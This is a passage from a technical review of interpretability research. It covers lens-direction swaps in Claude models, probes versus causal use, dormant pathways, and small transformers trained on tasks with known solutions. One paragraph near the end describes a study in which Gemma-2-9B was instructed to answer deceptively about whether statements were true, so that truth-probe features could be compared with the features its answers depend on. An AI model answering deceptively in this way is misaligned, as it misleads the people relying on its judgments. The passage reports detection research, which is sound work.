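The lens directions for two concepts usually overlap, so a dot product with one of them also picks up some of the other. To separate them, Anthropic's researchers put the two directions $v_s$ and $v_t$ into a matrix $V = [v_s\; v_t]$ and compute the coordinates $c = V^{+}x$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$. They then exchange the two coordinates, an operation written $\sigma$, and leave everything at right angles to both directions unchanged:

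$$x' = x + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big).$$

Suppose $v_s = (1, 0)$ stands for "spider", $v_t = (0.6, 0.8)$ stands for "ant", and the state is $(3.6, 0.8)$. The state equals $3v_s + 1v_t$, so its coordinates are 3 and 1. Its dot products with the two vectors are 3.6 and 2.8, which make the concepts look almost equally active. Swapping the coordinates produces $1v_s + 3v_t = (2.8, 2.4)$.

### Intermediate results that the model never writes

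A model completing "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" has to identify the animal, although "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. In Sonnet 4.5, the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" at every token position changed the model's first choice from 8 to 6. The researchers repeated the test on 50 two-step questions, with a random replacement from the same category each time. The model's first choice changed to the answer that fit the replacement in 54% of trials in Haiku 4.5, the smallest of the three Claude models tested, and in 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

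A less interesting explanation for such results is that the directions for "spider" and "8" might overlap, so that swapping in "ant" also swaps in a little of "6". *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* (Nanda, 2026), which Anthropic requested, describes a related possibility. A general direction for "Frenchness" might combine with one for "capital city" to give "Paris", without the model needing to identify France as a separate step.

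In the successful trials in Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect a median of about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answer. If either explanation were right, the two swaps should take effect at similar depths, so Nanda considers this good evidence against both. The result also fits a sequence in which the model first forms "spider" and then uses it to find the number.

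The researchers also tested whether the lens directions have a special role or whether any representation of the concept would work. For each of 90 questions, they found a direction for the unspoken concept by taking a difference of means, a method that does not use the lens. They split this direction into a part made up of 25 lens directions, which held only 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. They then swapped each part separately.

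| What the researchers swapped | Answer followed the swap |
|---|---|
| Lens directions of the two concepts | 60% |
| Lens part of the difference of means | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's lens coordinates held at their original values | 6% |

The remainder accounts for most of the variance but less than half of the effect. Most of that effect disappears when the concept cannot re-enter the lens directions, so the remainder seems to work mainly by making later layers write the new concept along those directions.

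An intermediate result can also be a plan. Sonnet 4.5 followed the line "The soldier marched into the night," with "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the model ended the line with "morning light" instead of "coming fight", so the planned rhyme also affected the word before it. In another test, the model had last chosen option A and read that the outcome had made it happy or sad. The lens showed words such as "repeat" or "switch" at the end of the prompt, and swapping them reversed the model's next choice in both cases. Nanda found this example particularly convincing because the model doesn't need to represent its strategy at that position to predict the next token.

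### One direction with several uses

A model can use the same direction in several operations. When the researchers swapped "France" for "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent in response to three prompts. They then extended the test to countries, months, animals and number words, with four kinds of question for each. The expected answer became the first choice in 76 of 192 swaps, and in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap.

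Success depended heavily on the category. At normal strength, 42 of 48 country swaps worked, but none of the 48 number swaps did. Month swaps fell in between, and animal swaps rarely worked. Swaps tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present along its lens direction. The model may therefore compute with small numbers outside these directions, or represent them along directions that do not match the lens directions for number tokens. Nanda gives a reason to expect such mismatches. Many models split numbers into separate digits, so a model could well have a direction for twenty-two even though its vocabulary has no token for it.

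Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a shorter account of the same research, argues that the questions must all use one shared representation of the country, because editing a copy used for only one question would not have changed the other answers. The experiment shows that the different operations read the same direction. But the researchers swapped the countries at every token position and across a band of layers, so the operations may read that direction from different places.

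### Arithmetic in successive layers

The lens can show numbers, although swapping them has been difficult. The researchers gave Opus 4.5 the problem "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", whose steps produce 21, 42, and 49. At the last token, all three numbers began to rise in the lens's rankings after the first third of the network. The number 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the network, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers.

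This ordering suggests that the model carries out dependent steps in successive layers of one forward pass, though the steps may not all happen at the last token. Everything needed to calculate 21 is available at the closing bracket, so the model could have calculated it there and copied it to the last token through attention.

The readable numbers might also be by-products of the calculation. The researchers report that they used activation patching and found the same depths to be causal. According to Nanda, the follow-up showed the same bands of layers using directions from average differences between states, which makes it less likely that the lens created the pattern. Nanda also notes that the published plots show only a sample of the model's layers, so the boundaries between steps may be less sharp than they look.

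### What a model can do without these directions

Swaps test whether changing a concept is enough to change the answer. To test which tasks depend on the lens directions, the researchers removed the ten most active directions at every position, across a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the removal would not directly prevent the model from outputting the answer.

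Removing these directions over the widest band reduced accuracy on two-step questions almost to zero. Scores stayed close to normal on multiple-choice exams, finding an answer in a passage, picking the odd one out, and judging sentiment or grammar. On analogies, ciphers, translation, summaries, sonnets and trivia questions, the model scored well below the intact Haiku 4.5.

The paper describes the unaffected tasks as ones that need only shallow classification, comparison or recall. In all of them, the model also picks a label, an option or a piece of the given text, whereas most of the affected tasks require it to produce something new. The ablation's effect might therefore depend partly on whether the model has to select an answer or produce one. The drop on trivia questions also fits poorly with Anthropic's statement that recalling simple facts does not involve the J-space.

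On school-level word problems, the ablation did much less damage when the model wrote out a chain of thought than when it answered directly. The researchers suggest that the written steps hold what the model would otherwise have to keep in its J-space. This is plausible, since later tokens can attend to a written 42 without needing an internal trace of it. A longer solution also gives the model more chances to recover from a mistake, which could explain part of the difference.

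A concept can be active along its lens direction even when the model's task doesn't depend on that direction. When the model read a Spanish passage, the lens showed "Spanish" whatever the task was. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the residual stream, the model said that the passage was in French, and it named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish, so it must have represented the language in some other way as well.

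The role of a direction can also change with depth. The researchers used sentences that implied a country or another concept and asked the model either to name it or to name something else. Removing the concept's direction in the early part of the J-space layers hardly affected the model's ability to name the concept, but made it about five times as likely to name the concept when asked for something else. Removing the direction in the late layers made the model less likely to name the concept in both tasks.

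### A replication in Qwen

Nanda, with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, applied the lens to Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model that is weaker than the Claude models. They averaged over 25 texts and wrote new test questions. The results were mixed:

- Tests involving other languages worked, both for reading the intermediate concept and for swapping it. So did a test with misspelled words.
- On two-step factual questions, swapping the intermediate initially seemed to have a weak effect, but swapping the answer always worked better.
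- The tests on poetry and arithmetic failed.

The result for factual questions is what we would expect if the swap changed the answer directly. Nanda suspects that the questions Qwen could answer were too easy and involved pairs such as France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. Experimental error or the model's lower ability may also explain the failures. Nanda still considers the core claims replicated and is convinced that models have some kind of working memory for intermediate results. This view has broad support, but the best evidence on two-step reasoning still comes from Anthropic's own models.

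Nanda expects errors in a lens direction to matter more for interventions than for reading. Suppose the model represents a concept along $f$, but the lens gives $v = 0.8f + 0.6e$, where $e$ is perpendicular to $f$ and represents something unrelated. The concept still raises the score along $v$, so it may still appear in the list of words. But if a state contains 5 units of $f$ and none of $e$, its amount along $v$ is 4, and removing this amount subtracts $4v = 3.2f + 2.4e$. This leaves 1.8 units of the concept in the state and shifts it by −2.4 units along $e$. Subtracting more of $v$ to remove the rest of the concept would also increase the unrelated change.

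The Qwen experiments contain a possible example. On sentences whose meaning or genre was unclear, the lens showed Chinese tokens that mean roughly "what does this mean". Pushing the states away from these directions made the model less likely to recognize puns or continue a rhyme, but removing the directions did little. Removal may have left part of the concept in place, or the stronger intervention may have disturbed something else. Nanda calls these findings preliminary.

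### Features that change how a model reasons

When a feature represents a particular intermediate result, we can predict the exact answer an edit should produce. For example, changing "spider" to "ant" should produce 6. Other features influence how the model approaches a problem. Editing them may change the length of the reasoning or the success rate, but we cannot predict a specific new answer. The "doubt" vector that Kang and colleagues subtracted from an altered number belongs to this second group, and the Chinese tokens in Qwen probably do too.

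*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Hong et al., 2025) identifies directions that distinguish questions requiring reasoning from those requiring recall. Shifting a model's states along these directions changed its performance on reasoning tasks. In *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, Galichin et al. (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to words that express reflection and uncertainty in a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Strengthening these features made the model write longer reasoning and somewhat improved its scores. The improvement could come from the extra written steps, so it is not evidence that the features contain any of the results the model needs.

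Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025), in *How Does Chain of Thought Think?*, came closer to testing the content of written reasoning. They gave school-level word problems to two Pythia models, once with a chain-of-thought prompt and once without. They then moved a small set of autoencoder features from the first run into the second. This raised the log probability of the correct answer in the 2.8-billion-parameter model but had no reliable effect in the 70-million-parameter one.

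The features from the larger model might carry intermediate results, or they might only mark the text as a worked solution and so make a numerical answer more likely. Moving features from a different problem's chain of thought could test this. If the answer to the original problem became just as likely, the features would not be carrying that problem's intermediate results.

### Removing the direction of the answer

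Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, edited the direction of the final answer. They wanted to know whether a model has already settled on an answer while it is still writing its reasoning. They took the answer token's direction $d$, scaled to length one, from the unembedding matrix and changed the state at the last token to

$$x' = x - \alpha\,(x \cdot d)\,d.$$

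The model then generated a new response, and the researchers counted how often its answer changed from correct to incorrect or the reverse. They tested four layers, from halfway through the network to near its end. The largest effect was in a DeepSeek-R1 model with 32 billion parameters on ProsQA, a set of planning problems with invented words. From the earliest layer to the latest, correctness changed in 10%, 25%, 55% and 30% of cases. On competition mathematics, the effect in the same model was largest at the earliest layer, at 40%. On difficult science questions, the effect never exceeded 10%.

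Li and colleagues conclude that the answer direction is causally relevant, but their evidence is weaker than it first appears. The 55% figure represents 11 of 20 problems, which is compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. They also tried values of 1, 3, 5 and 10 for $\alpha$ and reported the one that changed the answer's probability most. Only $\alpha = 1$ removes the direction. With $\alpha = 10$, the edited state contains −9 times the original amount, which is probably far outside the normal range.

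Some responses show signs of such a disturbance. At $\alpha = 5$, one began normally and then repeated fragments of the answer word, and at $\alpha = 10$, another contained only such fragments. These cases can count as changes from correct to incorrect even though the model has stopped producing usable text. Editing random directions with the same strength would show how much of the effect is specific to the answer.

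### Dormant pathways

An edit can produce exactly the expected answer even if the model does not use the edited direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that simply returns its input. Given an input $x$, the network computes three hidden numbers $h = (x, 0, x)$ and the output

$$y = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3.$$

Only the third hidden number, $h_3$, passes the input to the output. The first, $h_1$, varies with the input but does not affect the output, and the second, $h_2$, could affect the output but is always zero. Suppose the original input is 1 and the donor's input is 5, and we replace the hidden state's component along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the donor's. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The edited network gives the donor's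 output although $h_3$, which normally determines the output, is still 1. The edit used the difference between the two inputs in $h_1$ to activate $h_2$, a normally dormant pathway.

Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 Small on the sentences about Mary and John. They trained directions to make the model behave as if the two names had changed places. They measured success as the percentage by which the swap reduced the model's preference for the correct name, so a score above 100% means the preference reversed on average.

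| What the researchers patched | Direction inside the MLP of layer 8 | Direction in the residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Trained direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part of the MLP direction eliminated most of the effect, even though that part cannot affect the MLP's output. If the direction represented something the model uses, removing that part should have made little difference. Patching everything inside the MLP slightly strengthened the correct answer. The researchers even found an effective direction after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers.

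The direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, with the disconnected part defined as the part that the three main name-copying heads cannot use in their queries. It was also similar to the direction to which those heads' attention is most sensitive. The residual stream is less exposed to the problem for two reasons. First, the inside of this MLP has 3,072 dimensions but its output has only 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. The researchers found no such unused dimensions in the residual stream after layer 8. Second, every update to a position goes through its residual stream, so the original information from earlier components cannot bypass the edited state.

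Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), some of whom had developed the method for training directions, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the definition would also reject intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the cases found in practice came from how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. Makelov and colleagues concede part of the first point for their small network, where rotating the axes of the hidden layer makes the illusory and faithful directions swap roles. They consider this less of a problem in a real transformer, where such a rotation would have to mix the MLP with the residual stream.

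The objection is weaker against the lens swaps than against trained directions. Anthropic's researchers edited the residual stream, using a lens computed from general text and not optimized for the test questions. A change that never affects the output also adds nothing to the average Jacobian, so a lens direction cannot have a disconnected part like the one in the small network. Swaps also mostly failed when the original concept was barely active, whereas an edit that relied on a dormant pathway would not need the concept to be active already. The edited states may still be unnatural, especially at double strength.

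### Edits that reach later tokens

A successful feature edit is compatible with a large role for attention. An edit at an earlier position can affect the answer only through attention, because only attention carries information between positions. Most lens swaps do not test this dependence because they change every position, including the one from which the model predicts the answer.

In one experiment in the workspace paper that does test this, the researchers told the model that someone might have inserted a thought into its internal states and asked it to report what it noticed. They added the direction for a concept such as "lightning" only while the model processed the user's message. The model reported the concept at the appropriate point in its reply and not before. The information had stayed in the states at earlier positions until attention heads moved it to the position where the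 model needed it.

The researchers then looked for heads whose value and output matrices amplify lens directions and copy them accurately. They set the outputs of the top 1% of heads in the J-space layers to zero. The model then reported the added concept 9% of the time, down from 54%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers did not lower this rate, so the effect of the feature edit depended on the selected heads. On ordinary text, removing the selected heads changed the most likely next token at only 5% of positions, compared with 2% for the random heads.

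Removing whole heads does not isolate the effect of their attention weights, but other measurements suggest that lens directions mostly represent content that heads copy. These directions align above chance with the heads' query and key matrices, but much more strongly with their value and output matrices. When the researchers computed the lens with attention weights held fixed, it worked about as well and sometimes gave directions with a larger causal effect. These measurements average over many heads and texts, so they do not rule out features that act mainly by redirecting attention, such as the routing feature that Sun and colleagues found in multiple-choice questions.

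## Small trained models whose task has a known solution

Researchers who want to edit an intermediate result in a large language model usually have to guess what that result is. They can avoid guessing by training a small model on a single task with a known solution, such as a formula that specifies the quantities a step-by-step calculation would produce. They can then check whether each quantity is present in the residual stream, and separately test whether the model's answer depends on it.

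### What a linear probe measures

To look for a quantity, researchers usually fit a linear probe. They run the model on many inputs, record the residual state $x$ at one position and layer, and choose a vector $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot x + b$$

comes as close as possible to the known quantity $y$. They then test the probe on new inputs. A common score is

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y - \hat{y})^2}{\sum (y - \bar{y})^2},$$

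where $\bar{y}$ is the average of $y$. A score of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the probe does no better than always predicting the average.

If the probe succeeds, the quantity can be decoded from that state. The model uses the quantity only if its later computation depends on it. A probe can't test this, because the researchers choose $w$ and no later layer has to read the state along $w$.

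A probe can also succeed by detecting something that is only correlated with the quantity. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) reports that probes perfectly separated deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning in a language model. But each kind of problem came from a different dataset with its own format, and accuracy fell to chance once the researchers corrected for format.

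### Extracting one digit of a number

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, trained transformers to find a single digit of a number $N$ written in base $B$. The digit's position $D$ counts from the right, starting at zero, and the answer is

$$y = \left\lfloor \frac{N}{B^D} \right\rfloor \bmod B.$$

The half-brackets mean rounding down, and "mod $B$" means the remainder after division by $B$. In base 16, for example, 255 has two digits, both equal to 15, because 255 = 15 × 16 + 15. The table works through the formula for $D = 1$ and for three variations.

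| $N$ | $B$ | $D$ | $B^D$ | $N/B^D$ | Rounded down | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 255 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 15.94 | 15 | 15 |
| 100 | 16 | 1 | 16 | 6.25 | 6 | 06 |
| 255 | 10 | 1 | 10 | 25.5 | 25 | 05 |
| 255 | 16 | 2 | 256 | 0.996 | 0 | 00 |

The researchers trained three 10-layer models from scratch on numbers up to 999 and bases from 2 to 30. The models were exactly right on an average of 99.83% of the number and base pairs that were not in the training data.

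The test prompts give $N$, then $B$, then $D$, so attention can bring the number and the base to the position of $D$. Probes at that position recovered $B^D$ with $R^2 = 1.00$ after layer 0, the first layer, and the quotient $N/B^D$ with $R^2 = 0.96$ after layer 2. The answer was most readable at an output position after the last layer ($R^2 = 0.94$). One would guess from these results that the model computes the quotient at the position of $D$ and passes it to the output.

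However, probes could also read much of this information from untrained networks of the same design, in some cases nearly as well. For the quotient, training closed at most about a third of the gap between the untrained network's score and a perfect one. A likely reason is that random attention heads still copy a mixture of the earlier tokens to the position of $D$, and random MLPs combine this mixture in many ways. A probe can then assemble an approximate quotient from the 384 numbers in the state.

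To find out what the model uses, Darade and Thorat masked attention from the two output positions (one per answer digit) to the position of $D$.

| Layers masked | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.83% |
| 0–1 | 73.08% |
| 0–2 | 55.85% |
| 0–9 (all) | 32.06% |
| 1–9 | 35.06% |
| 2–9 | 91.04% |
| 4–9 | 99.75% |

The 32% that remains with every layer masked may reflect guessing. In the larger bases, most of these numbers have two or three digits, so a model with access to $N$ and $B$ but not $D$ has only a few possible answers.

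Attention in layer 1 mattered most. It reads the state at the position of $D$ after layer 0, so the outputs depend mainly on what that position contains very early. Probes read the quotient best from slightly later states, but they could already read it well from the early ones. Masking alone can't show whether the outputs depend on the quotient or just on $D$.

The researchers settled this by replacing, in every layer, the keys and values that the outputs read from the position of $D$ with those from a donor run. They left that position's own residual stream unchanged.

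Suppose the original problem is 255 in base 16, with $N = 255$, $B = 16$ and $D = 1$. If the outputs read the quotient, a donor with $N = 100$ should replace 15.94 with 6.25 and change the answer from 15 to 06. A donor with $B = 10$ should replace it with 25.5 and change the answer to 05, or to 09 if the outputs still use the original base to take the remainder. If the outputs read only $D$, neither donor should have any effect, but a donor with $D = 2$ should change the answer to 00.

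The results matched the prediction for models that read only $D$. Donors that differed only in $N$ or only in $B$ never changed the answer. When the donor differed only in $D$, the models gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. Replacing the keys and values in layer 1 alone produced the donor's answer in 67.63% of cases on average, ranging from 43% to 81% across the three models.

The evidence that the outputs read $D$ rather than a quotient comes from the two null results, since a donor with a different $D$ would change the answer in either case. These null results are more convincing than most because the researchers replaced everything the outputs could read from this position, and the same intervention worked almost perfectly for $D$. But they counted only exact answers, so they could have missed a weak influence of the quotient on the logits. They also replaced keys and values together,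 so the experiment doesn't show whether $D$ redirects attention or serves as content that heads copy.

Darade and Thorat then searched for a small set of attention connections sufficient for the task. Keeping about 20% of the candidate connections preserved 93.4% accuracy, and in this reduced network $N$, $B$ and $D$ reached the outputs by mostly separate routes. The model therefore probably combines the three numbers at the output positions, where it may still calculate a quotient. The researchers did not analyse that calculation and do not claim that the model avoids the formula.

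They suggest that the quotient at the position of $D$ may be a by-product. Every position passes through the same MLPs, so weights that help combine the numbers at the output also act on the state at $D$.

### Finding the matching bracket

In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer on sequences of balanced brackets. After "([{", the only closing bracket allowed is "}", so the model has to find the most recent bracket that is still open. The researchers also looked for depth, which is the number of brackets currently open, and for the distance between two brackets in the tree that the nested pairs form.

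In the second layer, the head gave at least about 98% of its attention to the matching open bracket. Masking this connection lowered accuracy for pairs at least ten positions apart by an average of 96.7 percentage points across four harder versions of the task. Masking a random connection lowered it by 1.4 points.

Probes decoded depth and distance less accurately than the paper's title suggests. In the basic version of the task, their predictions correlated with the true values at 0.67 for depth and 0.35 for distance. The distance probe had an $R^2$ of −0.17, so its predictions were worse than always predicting the average.

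Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had no effect on accuracy in the harder versions. For distance, the researchers removed different numbers of directions from states with 64 dimensions:

| Directions removed | Change in accuracy, probe's directions | Change in accuracy, random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.0 points | −19.7 points |
| 8 | −1.5 points | −48.5 points |
| 16 | −31.6 points | −62.5 points |
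| 32 | −45.8 points | −75.1 points |

Removing up to eight of the probe's directions barely changed behaviour. But the researchers fitted the probes to final-layer states and apparently removed the directions there too. By that point, the head had already found the matching bracket. The test shows that the final prediction doesn't depend on these directions, but attention may have depended on them earlier.

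Another of their experiments suggests that it did. The researchers translated the probe's directions into the head's queries and keys, removed them from both, and recalculated the attention weights. The matching bracket's share of attention fell by 78 percentage points when they removed 8 dimensions, by 82 points when they removed 16, and by 89 points when they removed 32.

Sharma and colleagues do not report accuracy for this test, so it does not show that the model's behaviour also changed. The behaviour probably did change, because masking the connection completely is so damaging. But the matching bracket would still have received roughly 10% to 20% of the attention, compared with about 1% if the head attended equally to all positions, and this may sometimes be enough to identify it. The paper also gives no results for removing random dimensions from the queries and keys, so the size of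 the intervention could explain part of the drop. The researchers conclude that attention probably uses the decodable directions, so "decodable but unused" would be too strong a description.

Removing a probe's direction can also leave the information in the state. In an example from *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026), a state contains the same quantity twice, $h = (y, y)$, and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that direction leaves $(0, y)$, so the original probe fails, but a new probe or a later layer can still read the second copy. In trained models, Jiang found that a newly fitted probe recovered the original accuracy after the removal.

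Jiang then removed directions one at a time until no linear probe did better than chance. In two small pretrained models, this reduced accuracy by 71% and 89% in relative terms, while removing the same number of random directions reduced it by less than 3%.

This objection weakens the bracket study's null result for depth, which comes from removing a single probe's direction, but it doesn't imply that the bracket models use depth. Jiang trained models to output the quantity being probed, so removing it completely was bound to impair their output, whereas the bracket models only had to predict the next bracket. Darade and Thorat's test avoids the problem because it replaces everything that the outputs receive from a position, rather than relying on a direction found by a probe.

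Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, proved that a two-layer transformer can match brackets while attending equally to all available positions. The contributions of each matched pair cancel out, leaving only those of the brackets still open. They also trained models from 40 random starting points. The models reached at least 97% accuracy, but their attention patterns differed almost as much as random patterns do, with an average difference of about 2.2 compared with 2.85. An attention pattern from one trained model is therefore weak evidence about what the task requires.

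### Attention weights and the most influential inputs

*Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (Konda, 2026) examines a model trained to determine the rank of an elliptic curve, a curve with an equation such as $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$. A curve of rank 0 has finitely many points with rational coordinates, and a curve of rank 1 has infinitely many. The model receives 128 numbers, $a_1$ to $a_{128}$. For a prime $p$, $a_p$ reflects how many solutions the equation has modulo $p$, and the values at primes determine all the others. A special token collects the information the model uses to predict the rank.

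Konda trained 50 two-layer models, which classified about 99% of curves correctly, and analysed the most typical one in detail. Konda compared the special token's attention to each input with the effect of patching the state at that input's position. An effect of 1 would mean that the patch completely switched the model's preference from one rank to the other.

| Input | Patching effect | Attention in one first-layer head |
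|---|---|---|
| $a_{31}$ | 0.034 | Below 0.01 |
| $a_{13}$ | 0.031 | 0.095 |
| $a_{11}$ | Below 0.01 | 0.101 |

The input with the largest effect, $a_{31}$, received almost no attention from this head, and the input that received the most attention was not among the ten most influential. Konda concludes that attention correctly shows that primes matter but not which primes matter most, and compares this with Jain and Wallace's results on text classifiers.

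The known solution is a reason to be cautious about the patching results too. The Mestre–Nagao sum, an established way to estimate the rank, gives $a_p$ the weight $(\log p)/p$. Konda found that three of the five neurons that best identify rank-0 curves follow these weights almost exactly. Since $a_p$ can be as large as $2\sqrt{p}$, the most a prime can contribute to the sum is proportional to $(\log p)/\sqrt{p}$, which is 0.72 for 11 and 0.62 for 31. So 11 should matter slightly more than 31, which fits the attention weights better than the patching effects.

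Konda's method of comparison may explain the mismatch. The attention weights in the table come from one of the model's eight heads, while patching measures the combined effect of all eight. Ten other inputs, such as $a_{22}$ and $a_{33}$, depend on $a_{11}$, and patching $a_{11}$ leaves them unchanged. Only three others depend on $a_{31}$. Konda also does not say whether the patches came before or after the first layer. If they came after it, heads in that layer had already read $a_{11}$, and patching would miss that part of its effect. The experiment is good evidence that one head's attention weights can rank inputs very differently from patching, but weak evidence that the model relies more on $a_{31}$ than on $a_{11}$.

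### When models use what a probe finds

In other small models, patching has confirmed that decodable information affects the output, although sometimes only for certain inputs. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) trained a 6-layer transformer to find the path from the root of a tree to a chosen end point. At the answer position, the model works backwards from the end point one step per layer, for at most five steps. Meanwhile, it computes other stretches of path and stores them at tokens whose own content it no longer needs. A probe recovered these stretches with a score of 92.8 out of 100.

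The researchers then replaced the states at these tokens with states from a different tree. This had no effect on paths of up to four steps, very little effect on paths of five, and a considerable effect on longer ones. If they had tested only short paths, the stored information would have seemed irrelevant.

*Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (Bai, Pres and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar form of storage in a two-layer model that multiplies four-digit numbers. Judging by its attention patterns, heads in the first layer bring pairs of digits together at earlier tokens, and heads in the second layer collect the resulting products when the model writes the answer. Probes recovered the running sum needed for each answer digit much more accurately from this model than from one that had failed to learn the task.

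When Bai and colleagues added a training objective that made the running sum decodable by a linear probe, the model learned to multiply. Representing the sum therefore helped the model learn, but this doesn't prove that the finished model reads the sum along the probe's direction.

Conversely, a model can depend on states from which a probe can barely read the relevant quantity. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines a transformer that counts objects in images. In the middle layers, patching the states at the objects' positions changed the model's count, even though probes could barely read the total there. In the final layers, probes could read the total at those positions, but patching them had no effect. A plausible explanation is that each object's state contributes to the total without containing it, and attention combines these contributions elsewhere.

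### How far the results carry to large language models

The digit experiment shows that a quantity can be read from a transformer's activations even when a major route to the answer does not carry it. It cannot show how common this is in a language model with billions of parameters. A large model uses the same weights for many tasks, so a quantity irrelevant to one answer may be needed for another.

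Narrow tasks can also favour particular mechanisms. Sharma and colleagues note that their task depends on retrieving a single token, which may encourage sharply focused attention. They add that tasks combining several quantities might show a smaller gap between the information that can be decoded from a model and the information it uses. The layers involved will probably differ in large models too. Darade and Thorat's models relied mainly on attention in the second and third of ten layers, whereas the critical layers in large models are often near the middle.

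Differences between training runs also limit the conclusions. Darade and Thorat found almost the same connections in all three of their models, but one of the additional bracket models located the matching bracket in its first layer instead of its second.

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained GPT-2 and Pythia models to track objects through a series of rearrangements. The models consistently learned one of two methods, and sometimes the order of the training examples alone determined which. Pythia models tended to learn one method if pretrained on ordinary text and the other if trained from scratch. A mechanism found in a model trained from scratch may therefore differ from the one in a pretrained model of the same design. Model size made little difference, and probing and patching always indicated the same method for a given model.

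*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence of a gap between the information that can be decoded from a larger model and the information the model uses. The researchers instructed Gemma-2-9B to answer deceptively when judging whether statements were true. They used a sparse autoencoder to compare two sets of features: those most closely aligned with a truth probe, and those to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Only about 12% of the top features were in both sets.

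Removing these shared features changed between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many the researchers removed. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe changed fewer answers (6%), but still more than removing random features (1%). The gap between shared and probe-only features was smaller when the researchers selected features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, removing shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing probe-only features changed 8.5%.

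In other cases, a probe's direction clearly affects a large model's answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that probes could often predict a model's final answer before the model began its chain of thought. Pushing the model's internal states along the probe's direction changed the answer much more often than pushing them in an orthogonal direction.

In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 3 million parameters to combine up to six numbers to reach a target. The model writes out each attempt and goes back when it reaches a dead end. By the end of a solution, probes could predict whether the final answer would be correct with a score of about 0.94, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But pushing the model's states in the direction of correctness did not consistently improve its answers.

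Nwadike and colleagues conclude that correctness can be decodable without providing a useful direction for steering. Making a state resemble those from successful attempts doesn't supply the next calculation. But the signal might still affect when the model backtracks. Measuring whether the same intervention changes how often it backtracks would test this.
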